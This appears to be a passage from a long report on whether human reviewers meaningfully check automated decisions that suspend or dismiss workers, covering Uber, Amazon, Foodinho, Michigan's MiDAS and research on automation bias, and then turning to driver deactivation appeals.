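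Both findings can be true because Uber's software could suspend a driver first, and the risk team could review the case later, before the closure became permanent. For the driver, that review came after the suspension had taken effect. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that these decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

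Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and did not become permanent without human review. Uber also said that it had never automated permanent deactivation and that few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Immediately suspending a suspected cheat has some merit, because a driver who is inflating fares may cost passengers money on every trip until somebody stops it. But the suspicions Reuters describes were about unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber could refund a passenger for a detour, while the driver lost all income from the platform during the suspension. Software can also measure a detour without being able to determine the reason for it, as with the undelivered parcel behind a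 locked gate in Phoenix.

The company and the authority contradict each other on whether account closures for low ratings were automated. They may mean different things by "automated" if, for instance, an employee released a list of closures that the software had drawn up. Records showing who approved the 126 closures, when, and what they read beforehand would probably settle the matter. Spending half an hour on each file would have taken 63 hours, less than two working weeks for one person, so the number of cases was not much of an obstacle to reviewing them.

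The count of 126 drivers is less helpful to Uber's complaint about the size of the fine, because it covers only one year out of roughly five and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126 therefore overstates the amount per driver, at about €6.5 million. According to PPC Land, the authority has not published a total for the drivers affected. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

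Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that Uber has appealed and that the authority accepts Uber has since changed its practices. The fine could still fall, since courts often reduce or cancel such fines after years of appeals. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation. In another collective claim, the foundation WIE International argues that the same ban applies when Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates their trips.

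### Dismissals in Amazon's warehouses

Uber's lawyers argued that people had made the decisions, while a lawyer for Amazon in the United States once argued nearly the opposite. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019), published in The Verge, describes a signed letter in which the lawyer said Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one facility for missing productivity quotas between August 2017 and September 2018.

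Amazon dismissed about 300 workers at a Baltimore warehouse over productivity, according to Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity*. Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate. According to documents quoted in Conservative Daily News' *Robots Track, Fire Thousands Of Amazon Employees Every Year, Report Suggests*, it "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". The same article puts the warehouse's full-time workforce at about 2,500, so the dismissals came to about 12% of that workforce in a little over a year.

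The system also recorded "time off task", the time a worker spends paused or on a break. Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could always override the system. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that the company then said the outside lawyer had been wrong to describe the firings as automatic. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 employees in Baltimore had "turned over" for reasons related to productivity, and said that terminations there had been falling for two years. "Turned over" is vaguer than "fired" and might include people who quit under pressure.

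The lawyer wrote the letter to the National Labor Relations Board after a dismissed worker brought a charge against Amazon. The board is a federal agency that handles, among other things, complaints that an employer punished someone for union activity. Saying that no supervisor chose whom to dismiss can help an employer there, because a supervisor who took no part can hardly have been retaliating. Uber had reason to emphasize its staff's involvement because it faced a law that restricts automated decisions. Each company gave the account of human involvement that suited its dispute, and neither account is good evidence without records of what the reviewers did.

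The letter deserves some weight because Amazon's lawyer signed it and sent it to a federal agency, but she may well have misunderstood how the company's system worked. The two accounts could also both be largely true. If software issues a termination that goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it, supervisors can override the system, yet most terminations can still happen without their input. A busy supervisor who does nothing has in effect approved the dismissal, whereas a system that required a signature would keep the worker in the job until a supervisor acted.

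Three hundred dismissals in about 13 months is five or six a week. That seems few enough for someone to speak to each worker and check for a broken scanner or a day spent training on a new task. There were presumably far more automatic warnings, which would have been harder to check in all cases.

In PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers*, Daniel, a warehouse worker, describes similar conditions at Amazon's sites in Canada. He says workers can barely hit their targets if they go to the washroom, stretch or have equipment trouble, which he says is common. Gagandeep Kaur, an organizer at a workers' centre, refers to an "auto termination process". Both are critics of the company, and their statements do not show how often supervisors stepped in. Equipment trouble is still a good test of an override, because the software can count a worker's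 scans accurately and still be wrong to flag the worker.

For the warehouses, as for Flex, the missing number is how many proposed dismissals the managers stopped.

### Foodinho and the account of Sebastian Galassi

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, an Italian food delivery company in the Glovo group. In the first decision, of 10 June 2021, the Garante fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to change how it processed riders' data and to verify that the algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate. This was the authority's first decision about delivery riders, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021).

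Sebastian Galassi, a rider, died after a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022, during a delivery for Foodinho. An automated message about the closure of his account followed. After the press reported that the company had disconnected him, the authority opened the second investigation on its own initiative (Garante Privacy (2024)). Inspectors worked at the company's offices on six days between December 2022 and July 2023.

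The message suggests that nobody checked the closure against the rider's last delivery. Anyone who had looked would probably have learned of the accident, or at least seen that the delivery had ended unusually and asked why. The software may have worked as its designers intended, treating this rider like any other who had stopped responding. One message does not show how often Foodinho closed accounts by mistake.

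On 13 November 2024, Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that the standard messages about blocked and deactivated accounts did not tell couriers that they could contest the decision or ask for their account back. The company had also processed data automatically without the safeguards the law requires. GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists Article 22(3) among the provisions in the case. Where the law allows an automated decision, this article requires the company to at least let the worker obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

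The case against Foodinho differs somewhat from the one against Uber, which claimed to have reviewers but could not show that they mattered. Foodinho's messages left couriers without the information they needed to ask for a reviewer. If few couriers contest their deactivations because they don't know they can, managers may mistake the low number of complaints for a sign that the software is accurate.

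The Italian authority could also learn things that would have been hard to bring out in a lawsuit, because a civil court depends largely on what the two sides submit. In Foodinho's case, an analysis of the app's network traffic revealed that it was sending data on riders' movements to undisclosed third parties. Foodinho had probably not looked into this until the investigators asked, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*. A company that doesn't know where its software sends data may also not know exactly how that software closes accounts, so its managers could describe the process honestly and still be wrong.

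According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Foodinho obtained extensions from 60 to 150 days to meet the authority's requirements and from 30 to 120 days to delete biometric data. The extensions gave the company until roughly the spring of 2025, about two and a half years after Galassi's death.

### Telling a decision from a confirmation

European data protection guidelines, as Metikoš summarizes them, say that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. These are sensible requirements, but a job description can satisfy them on paper. The cases against Uber, Amazon and Foodinho point to evidence that would be harder to fake:

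| What to find out | A record that would help |
|---|---|
| Did a person look before the worker lost access? | The times of the flag, the review and the block |
| What happens if the reviewer does nothing? | The software's settings for cases that nobody has opened |
| Did the worker know the accusation and answer it? | The message to the worker, the reply and what the reviewer did about it |
| Did the reviewer look beyond the flag? | The files and other evidence the reviewer opened |
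| Does review ever change the outcome? | The number of flags rejected, with the reasons |

The times of suspension and review matter because a company can truthfully say that people review every permanent closure even if its software suspends drivers days earlier. In a dispute like the one over Amazon's warehouses, the software's settings would show whether a supervisor had to approve a dismissal or only had the power to stop it.

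Hearing the worker was the main difference between plaintiff 3's case and those of the other Uber drivers, and it is probably the most useful of the five. The worker can supply facts that software tends to lack, such as a closed road or a broken scanner, but has to know the specific accusation first. A driver told only of "fraud" can deny it but can't say which trip the software got wrong.

The number of rejected flags is harder to interpret. If the software is nearly always right, a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything. The record becomes more telling as the cases accumulate. Suppose a team has reviewed 200 flags and rejected none. If 5% of flags are false, the probability that all 200 were correct is:

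0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Reviewers who approve all 200 of the software's flags have almost certainly missed something if the software is often wrong. If only 1% of flags are false, the probability that all 200 are correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the team may have had nothing to reject. So a company that defends a perfect approval rate also needs an independent estimate of how often its software is wrong. Rejections don't prove much on their own either, because a team might reject a few obvious errors and approve the rest without checking them.

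According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority argued in draft guidance from March 2025 that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. The second requirement is harder to meet than the first. A few case files would be better evidence of compliance with it than a protocol, especially files in which the driver gave an explanation, the reviewer checked it, and the account stayed open.

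## How well people review what a machine has decided

Judging whether a team rejects the right flags requires two rates, not just a count of rejections. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer stops, and the spoil rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. A reviewer who rejects every tenth flag without opening the file has a catch rate and a spoil rate of 10%, which is no better than rejecting flags at random.

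Whether a review reduces mistakes overall also depends on how good the software was to begin with. If f is the share of flags that are false, c the catch rate and s the spoil rate, then:

Share of wrong decisions without review = f

Share of wrong decisions with review = f(1 − c) + (1 − f)s

Suppose the software produces 1,000 flags, 100 of them false, and a reviewer overturns half of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones (these figures are invented). The reviewer spares 50 workers an undeserved sanction but lets 45 real violations go, so wrong decisions fall only from 100 to 95. If only 20 of the flags were false, the same reviewer would spare 10 workers and let 49 violations go, and wrong decisions would rise from 20 to 59.

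Even then, the review might be worth having, because the formula treats both mistakes as equally bad. When a manager wrongly clears a driver of tailgating, the camera will probably catch him again if he keeps doing it, but a driver whom the company wrongly dismisses has already lost his job. With 20 false flags, the review is worthwhile if a wrongful sanction is at least five times as bad as a missed violation. A dismissal is probably that much worse, but a verbal warning may not be.

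*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. A reviewer with automation bias accepts nearly everything, which lowers both the catch rate and the spoil rate, while algorithm aversion raises both. A company that tells its reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore get more rejections without better decisions.

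Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A manager who approves a mistaken flag makes an error of commission, acting on a wrong output. A planner who overlooks a late bus because the software gave no warning makes an error of omission. Review by exception is especially prone to errors of omission.

### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each call from 1 to 20 for risk. It labels the most worrying calls "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave one of these uninvestigated.

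Some of the program's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it sometimes showed the workers a score that was too high or too low, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the program's introduction, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

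The workers investigated 66% of all the calls that the program labelled as mandatory, but only 57% of those it mislabelled that way. They therefore overturned 43% of the wrong labels. They overturned 34% of all the mandatory labels, including the wrong ones, so they must have overturned somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. The difference between their overturn rates for wrong and right labels was therefore at least nine points, which is better than chance but not large.

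Both figures are imperfect measures of error. A label counted as "wrong" if the program would not have given it with correct data, but that does not prove that the child was safe. Workers also had good reasons to override some of the correct labels, such as a recent county investigation of the same family.

They did much better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that the program had underrated and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because the county accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services after an investigation, compared with 15% of the others. Overrated calls showed no such clear pattern except at the top of the scale. A false disciplinary flag is more like an overrated call, so the study is somewhat less reassuring for drivers than its main finding suggests.

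The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores and may simply have formed their own view of each case. They had information about the call, could look up the family's records, which still held the correct data, and had learned the job before the scores were introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they could not test each one separately because the study was retrospective. The study also doesn't show whether people who joined after the program was introduced would do as well. A manager who can see only a driver's rating has none of the advantages these workers had.

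### Biased and wrong advice in experiments

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when the software is biased. They recruited people online in the United States and asked them to pick three of five candidates for a job interview. Two white and two non-white candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes per job. In the first round they saw only the résumés, and in the next three they also saw recommendations from a simulated AI. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 rounds.

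Without recommendations, participants chose a mostly white shortlist for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white ones. The researchers also tested a milder bias, which they had measured in real language models. The AI then favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them.

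The candidates were equally good, so each recommendation was defensible on its own, and a participant who followed it was breaking a tie. The 90% therefore shouldn't be read as a catch rate of 10%. The bias was in the pattern across many shortlists, and each participant saw only three sets of recommendations. Similarly, if software flags drivers in one neighbourhood more often than those in another, a supervisor who reviews one flag at a time won't notice unless somebody compares the totals.

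The participants were also not recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who looked for candidates for 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter could look at the software's recommendations or skip them and search a database directly. Recruiters working alone treated men and women more equally than the software did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

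These recruiters may have done better than Wilson's participants because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender, and because they could search beyond the software's list. But they also decided for themselves when to use the recommendations, often according to the difficulty of the vacancy or its industry, so the difference may come partly from the kinds of jobs involved. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result.

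Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using high-quality AI, and benefited from lower-quality AI instead. If better software makes people check less, the errors they miss can cancel out the improvement. Suppose an update cuts the share of false flags from 10% to 5%, but reviewers then catch only 20% of them instead of 60%. Both before and after the update, 4% of all flags are false and get past the reviewers.

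Expertise gives reviewers only some protection against automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%, while the very experienced readers' share dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. All of them could see the mammograms, so giving a reviewer the original evidence is not enough to prevent automation bias.

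*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence questions, the kind a company would pass to a person under review by exception. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing its answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time. It may be better to send a supervisor an uncertain case without the software's guess.

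### What the averages show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination improved on people's results where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better.

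Two years later the same team repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the research, which came to 420 papers by 26 October. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that second comparison. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage.

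These averages are evidence against adding a reviewer who only repeats the software's task. A supervisor judging by eye whether a van was within 0.6 seconds of the next vehicle will probably do worse than the camera. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it supports letting the software measure the gap and the supervisor decide who caused it.

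The averages are also a poor measure of fairness to workers. A reviewer's overall accuracy can rise even as they catch fewer wrong flags, if they also overturn fewer correct ones.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state of Michigan used a program called MiDAS to find people who had cheated on unemployment benefits. It made some fraud findings entirely by itself and passed other cases to staff. The state later went back over 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

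| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a better-known figure, that the system was wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but this doesn't establish how well they reviewed the computer's flags. The state reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so the table leaves out the flags that investigators dismissed. Suppose investigators received the same mix as the computer-only group, with 85 false flags and 15 real ones in every 100, and upheld all the real ones. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have upheld about 12 false flags and stopped the other 73, or 86%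 of the false flags. But if only 44% of the flags they received were false, they could have approved every one and produced the same figure.

The mix probably did differ. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff cases as ones that also involved contact with the claimant. People who answer letters may differ from people who don't, for example because they have moved house. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS sent a questionnaire whenever it found a discrepancy in someone's records, and recorded deliberate fraud if no reply came within 10 or 14 days. It did the same when claimants ticked certain boxes, even if they said they had made an honest mistake.

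Staff who decided a case could apply the same rules, which the agency called logic trees, and might do very little themselves. An examiner opened a fraud case against Patti Jo Cahoo in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She says she never saw it. A year later the agency found her guilty of fraud because she hadn't replied, and billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. In Kristen Mendyk's case, a staff member's username appears where the file was opened, but the later stages are marked "batch", which means they were automatic. Those stages took several seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless concluded that an examiner had made the decisions.

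A reversal also didn't always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to cheat.

Many of the other mistakes came from a rule about wages. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks when they collected benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. An interim release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 of the staff cases, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. The wage rule accounted for 72% of the reversals. Only about 13% of the 14,454 findings were reversed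 for other reasons.

An investigator who applied the wage rule carefully would still have confirmed the false finding, because the agency's own rule was wrong. More care also would not help an Amazon manager who checks that a parcel came back from a locked building but is not allowed to ask why.

Michigan stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and said trained staff now made every decision. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal group, disputed this, telling Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". Both descriptions could have been partly right if staff still applied the old logic trees.

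### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring a person to check such systems can do harm. The requirement seems to address worries that government algorithms may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid, so it makes a system look safe enough to adopt. If people cannot oversee the algorithm reliably, its errors remain, while officials examine it less closely because of the rule and the agency can avoid responsibility for the damage.

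Michigan offers some support for this. The agency reviewed more than 20,000 computer-only findings in 2016 but left most of the staff cases until the following year, after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had raised concerns about them. Nearly 10,000 of those findings were wrong. The agency may have started with the worst group, but staff involvement probably made the other cases seem less urgent. Uber's description of its risk team likewise satisfied a court in 2021, but a higher court later asked what the team had done.

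Wilson's team similarly argues in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules calling for a human in the loop are not enough.

The Allegheny study is the best evidence against Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, although it predates Green's article and so isn't a direct reply to it. The call workers corrected some of the program's mistakes, especially when it underrated a child's risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that fully automating the decision would have been riskier. Green's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits workers who see little besides the score much better than it fits workers who have their own sources of information.

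Another possible reply is that the software may stay in use without a reviewer. Michigan ran MiDAS without any human decision in 40,195 cases, and 85% of the findings were wrong. Green could answer that the state might never have adopted such a system if it had first had to defend the algorithm on its merits.

Others would keep oversight but divide it up. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system in which a manager judges each applicant, a technician monitors the system's overall performance, and compliance officers investigate complaints of unfairness. This could catch the bias in Wilson's experiment, which no manager could have seen in a single shortlist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly suggests that people approve high-stakes cases individually and monitor the rest, because reviewers who must approve every case start rubber-stamping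 when there are too many.

Dividing the work only partly meets the objection, because it is no evidence that any of these people catch mistakes. Green's argument is strongest against a rule that only requires a person to be present, and much weaker against one that requires the agency, before relying on reviewers, to measure what share of mistakes they catch.

### Designing a better review

People appear to rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before seeing it, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people on identifying aircraft, letting them switch answers after they had given their own and seen the AI's. They switched to wrong advice less than 10% of the time, both at the US Military Academy and among the general public. The radiologists did far worse, but their task was different, so the comparison proves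 little by itself.

A supervisor reviewing a camera alert could watch the clip and write down what happened before learning what the software had detected. The supervisor would still know that the software had flagged something, and might keep looking until they found a fault. Mixing in some clips the software had not flagged would make this less likely. The order may also matter less if reviewers then look for their own evidence, as the Danish recruiters did.

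Explanations are a less certain remedy. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase reliance on wrong advice, but that they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A supervisor can easily check a time stamp that links to the moment when the gap closed, whereas a sentence stating that the driver was distracted may only make the flag sound more convincing.

The evidence is mixed on whether more time improves review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, so their results don't show whether more time would have helped. Extra time probably helps only if reviewers have a use for it. A supervisor can watch a 20-second clip twice in under a minute, but finding out when an apartment complex opens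 its gates may take a phone call and a wait until the office answers.

There is better evidence on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Many workplaces create this obstacle by letting a reviewer approve a decision with one click but requiring a form or a second signature to reject it.

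Authority to reverse a decision therefore depends partly on how much trouble reversing it causes. A consulting firm, CSG, advised Michigan to have examiners review MiDAS's recommendations and send a case to a manager whenever they disagreed. Allegheny County had a similar rule for its mandatory label, and its workers still overrode about a third of those calls, though they might have overridden more without the rule. For dismissals, it would make more sense to require a second signature to uphold a flag than to overturn one, as Uber said it did for closing accounts.

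Written reasons might help by making reviewers feel answerable for the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but this is only indirect evidence that written reasons would do the same. If the company asks for reasons only when a reviewer rejects a flag, rejecting becomes more work. The company should ask for reasons whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the flag, and they should be specific, such as which seconds of the clip show the violation. Auditors can also use the reasons to spot cursory review, for example when the same sentence appears in 200 files.

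A company could directly measure what share of the machine's errors its reviewers catch by planting flags it knows to be false. It usually cannot calculate this from ordinary cases because, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, judging a reviewer requires knowing the correct outcome, which may be unclear. The mammogram experiment used planted errors, but nobody seems to have published a test of the method in disciplinary reviews.

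Measuring a team's catch rate takes more than a handful of planted errors, but not a huge number. If the team catches 10 of 20, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. If it catches 50 of 100, the margin shrinks to about 10 points. Planting 100 errors at two a week takes about a year.

The planted cases also have to be as hard as the real ones. A flag for speeding while the van was parked is easy to reject, so rejecting it is weak evidence that the reviewer would notice a car cutting in. The company should plant some flags it knows are correct too, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It has to keep all the planted flags out of real drivers' records, including the ones reviewers approve.

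## Appeals after the decision has taken effect

Without planted flags, a company learns of its wrongful deactivations mainly from drivers who appeal. An appeal can bring out facts that no earlier reviewer had, if the driver knows the accusation.

### From the closed account to a decision

Many drivers first hear of an accusation when the app stops working. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance surveyed 341 drivers in the city who had lost their accounts, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed the answers. Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*, reports that 70% of those deactivated by Uber and 76% of those deactivated by Lyft said they had received no notice beforehand. Drivers also need to know when an incident happened to look for dash-cam footage of it, but among those cut off over customer complaints, 42% at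 Uber and 33% at Lyft said the company never told them, according to Wishnia, in *NYC App-Based Drivers*.

Some of these answers may describe an older practice. On 30 June 2025 Uber announced that it had begun telling drivers about complaints through a banner in the app, which stays up for seven days. In Wishnia's example, the driver learns that a passenger has accused them of asking inappropriate personal questions on 25 April. Drivers can respond through an online form. Uber says it leaves out further detail so that the driver can't identify the passenger, and that it followed the advice of women's safety advocates. That is a serious reason, since a driver may know where the passenger lives. But a driver who carried 20 people that day may not know which conversation the complaint is about.

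Lyft also handles complaints online. Its safety team contacts the passenger and any witnesses, checks the messages and route data, and makes a decision. If the driver appeals, another member of the team reviews the evidence. Lyft opposes hearings at which passengers would have to testify, because victims of a crime would have to relive it or risk the driver staying on the platform. The second reviewer may well be careful, but belongs to the same team as the first, and the driver never gets to question the passenger's account of what happened.

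In Washington State, a driver the company has blocked for at least three consecutive days can appeal outside the company with the help of the Drivers Union, which runs a resource centre under a state contract (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*). *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A union representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language, and collects emails, app messages and earnings records. The union's lawyers then ask the company why it closed the account and try to negotiate. If that fails, the case goes to a panel that includes a neutral member both sides have accepted. The panel can order back pay.

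An Australian driver who has worked regularly through a platform for at least six months can apply to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, within 21 days of being deactivated. Amazon Flex allows ten days for an appeal. The company must also offer the worker the option of speaking with a person instead of an automated support system, SBS reports.

Workers elsewhere often have only chat support. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026), a study from the Indian university IIT Madras, draws on interviews with 16 Indian platform workers and 21 other people with a stake in the industry. Workers used chat support more than any other feature of the apps, but it worked badly for penalties, missing payments and deactivations. They wanted their complaints to reach a human within a fixed time. Some of the other interviewees described deactivations without due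 process. The study included too few workers to show how often this happens, and one of its two authors used to work for an Indian platform. But it suggests that workers can have a support channel without a clear way to appeal.

A driver's persistence can matter as much as the merits of the case. Nicole Moore, president of the Californian group Rideshare Drivers United, said that drivers had to relentlessly call, email and visit Uber's and Lyft's offices, and described the process as "an exercise in wearing people down until they give up" (Asian Law Caucus). According to The Root, Uber replied that staff evaluate each case in detail and that drivers can submit photos or video when they appeal an eligible deactivation.

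### Suspending the driver while someone checks

The strongest reason for closing an account before hearing the driver is safety. If a passenger reports an assault and the driver keeps working during the investigation, other passengers are at risk. Suspending the driver pending review removes that risk and delays the permanent decision until someone has investigated the complaint and heard the driver's answer.

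Safety is a poor argument for suspending people over paperwork. A resolution centre in Seattle, which the Drivers Union ran before the state system replaced it, dealt mostly with what researchers called "minor" issues. Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*, cites an expired for-hire licence and a scanned document submitted in place of the original. About 44% of the cases involved the safety of passengers or vehicles. Uber says regulations force it to restrict drivers whose documents have problems. This may be true of an expired licence, but a scanned copy hardly endangers passengers, and the company could give the driver a few days to bring in the original.

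Suspensions can also last far longer than an investigation needs. Anwar Abdella, who had driven full time for Uber for nearly ten years, told Yoon-Hendricks that he pulled over one night because a drunk passenger was vomiting in his car. While he photographed the damage, he said, the passenger and her friend attacked him, and he drove off without them. They called the police, who soon dropped the case and found that he was not at fault. Uber had already deactivated his account in September 2022. He got no response until March, after the resolution centre had taken up his case, and Uber didn't reopen the account until August. He kept driving for Lyft, but said business was so slow that it was like working part time.

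For a driver, a suspension of almost a year is much the same as a dismissal. Australian law therefore treats a suspension as a deactivation if it leaves the person unable to work. FairWork Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) summarises a Fair Work Commission ruling on a 66-year-old driver for the ride-hailing company DiDi, whom a passenger accused of racist behaviour on 8 January 2026. DiDi suspended him, extended the suspension, and closed his account permanently on 27 January. Although he had applied to the Commission before the final notice arrived, it accepted the case, found the deactivation unfair and ordered DiDi to let him back.

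Washington's three-day threshold is a practical compromise. It gives a company two days to call both people and look at the route data before the driver gains a right to appeal. That won't be enough if the police are investigating, but it would have been plenty to check a scanned document.

Australia's Deactivation Code normally requires companies to warn a driver before deactivation. According to the law firm Marsdens' *Protections for employee-like workers*, a company can skip the warning if it reasonably decides that the driver's conduct calls for immediate suspension, but it must still send a preliminary notice before deactivating anyone. The original Code of December 2024 exempts deactivations for serious misconduct altogether (Australian Government (2024)). The Fair Work Commission records that Uber relied on this exemption when it ended the access of a driver named Al Hussein in June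 2025, after concluding that he had behaved in a sexually inappropriate way. He denies it. The exemption makes sense if the driver did what the passenger alleged, but an innocent driver loses most of the procedure when the accusation is most damaging, unless somebody first establishes whether the misconduct took place.

### Seattle and New York

The best-known figure on appeals comes from Seattle, where about 80% of the drivers helped by the resolution centre got their accounts back. For those reinstated, the median suspension was 111 days. Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023) report these figures in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a study of 1,420 cases from the centre, which operated from July 2021 to January 2023. The researchers worked at the University of Washington, which funded the study with the think tank New America. The Drivers Union, whose work the study examined,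 did not fund it but helped find drivers for focus groups and a survey of 134 people.

New York's figures look like the reverse. In the Taxi Workers Alliance survey, 95% of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. That leaves about eight drivers who had got back on Uber and two on Lyft.

The Independent Drivers Guild, which is partly funded by Uber, helps drivers appeal to a review panel that Uber runs. The Guild says that more than 4,000 New York drivers regained their accounts through its process in 2024, or 90% of the cases it opened. The Guild's president suggested that the people behind the survey might be victims of fraud. The Alliance regards the Guild as a company union.

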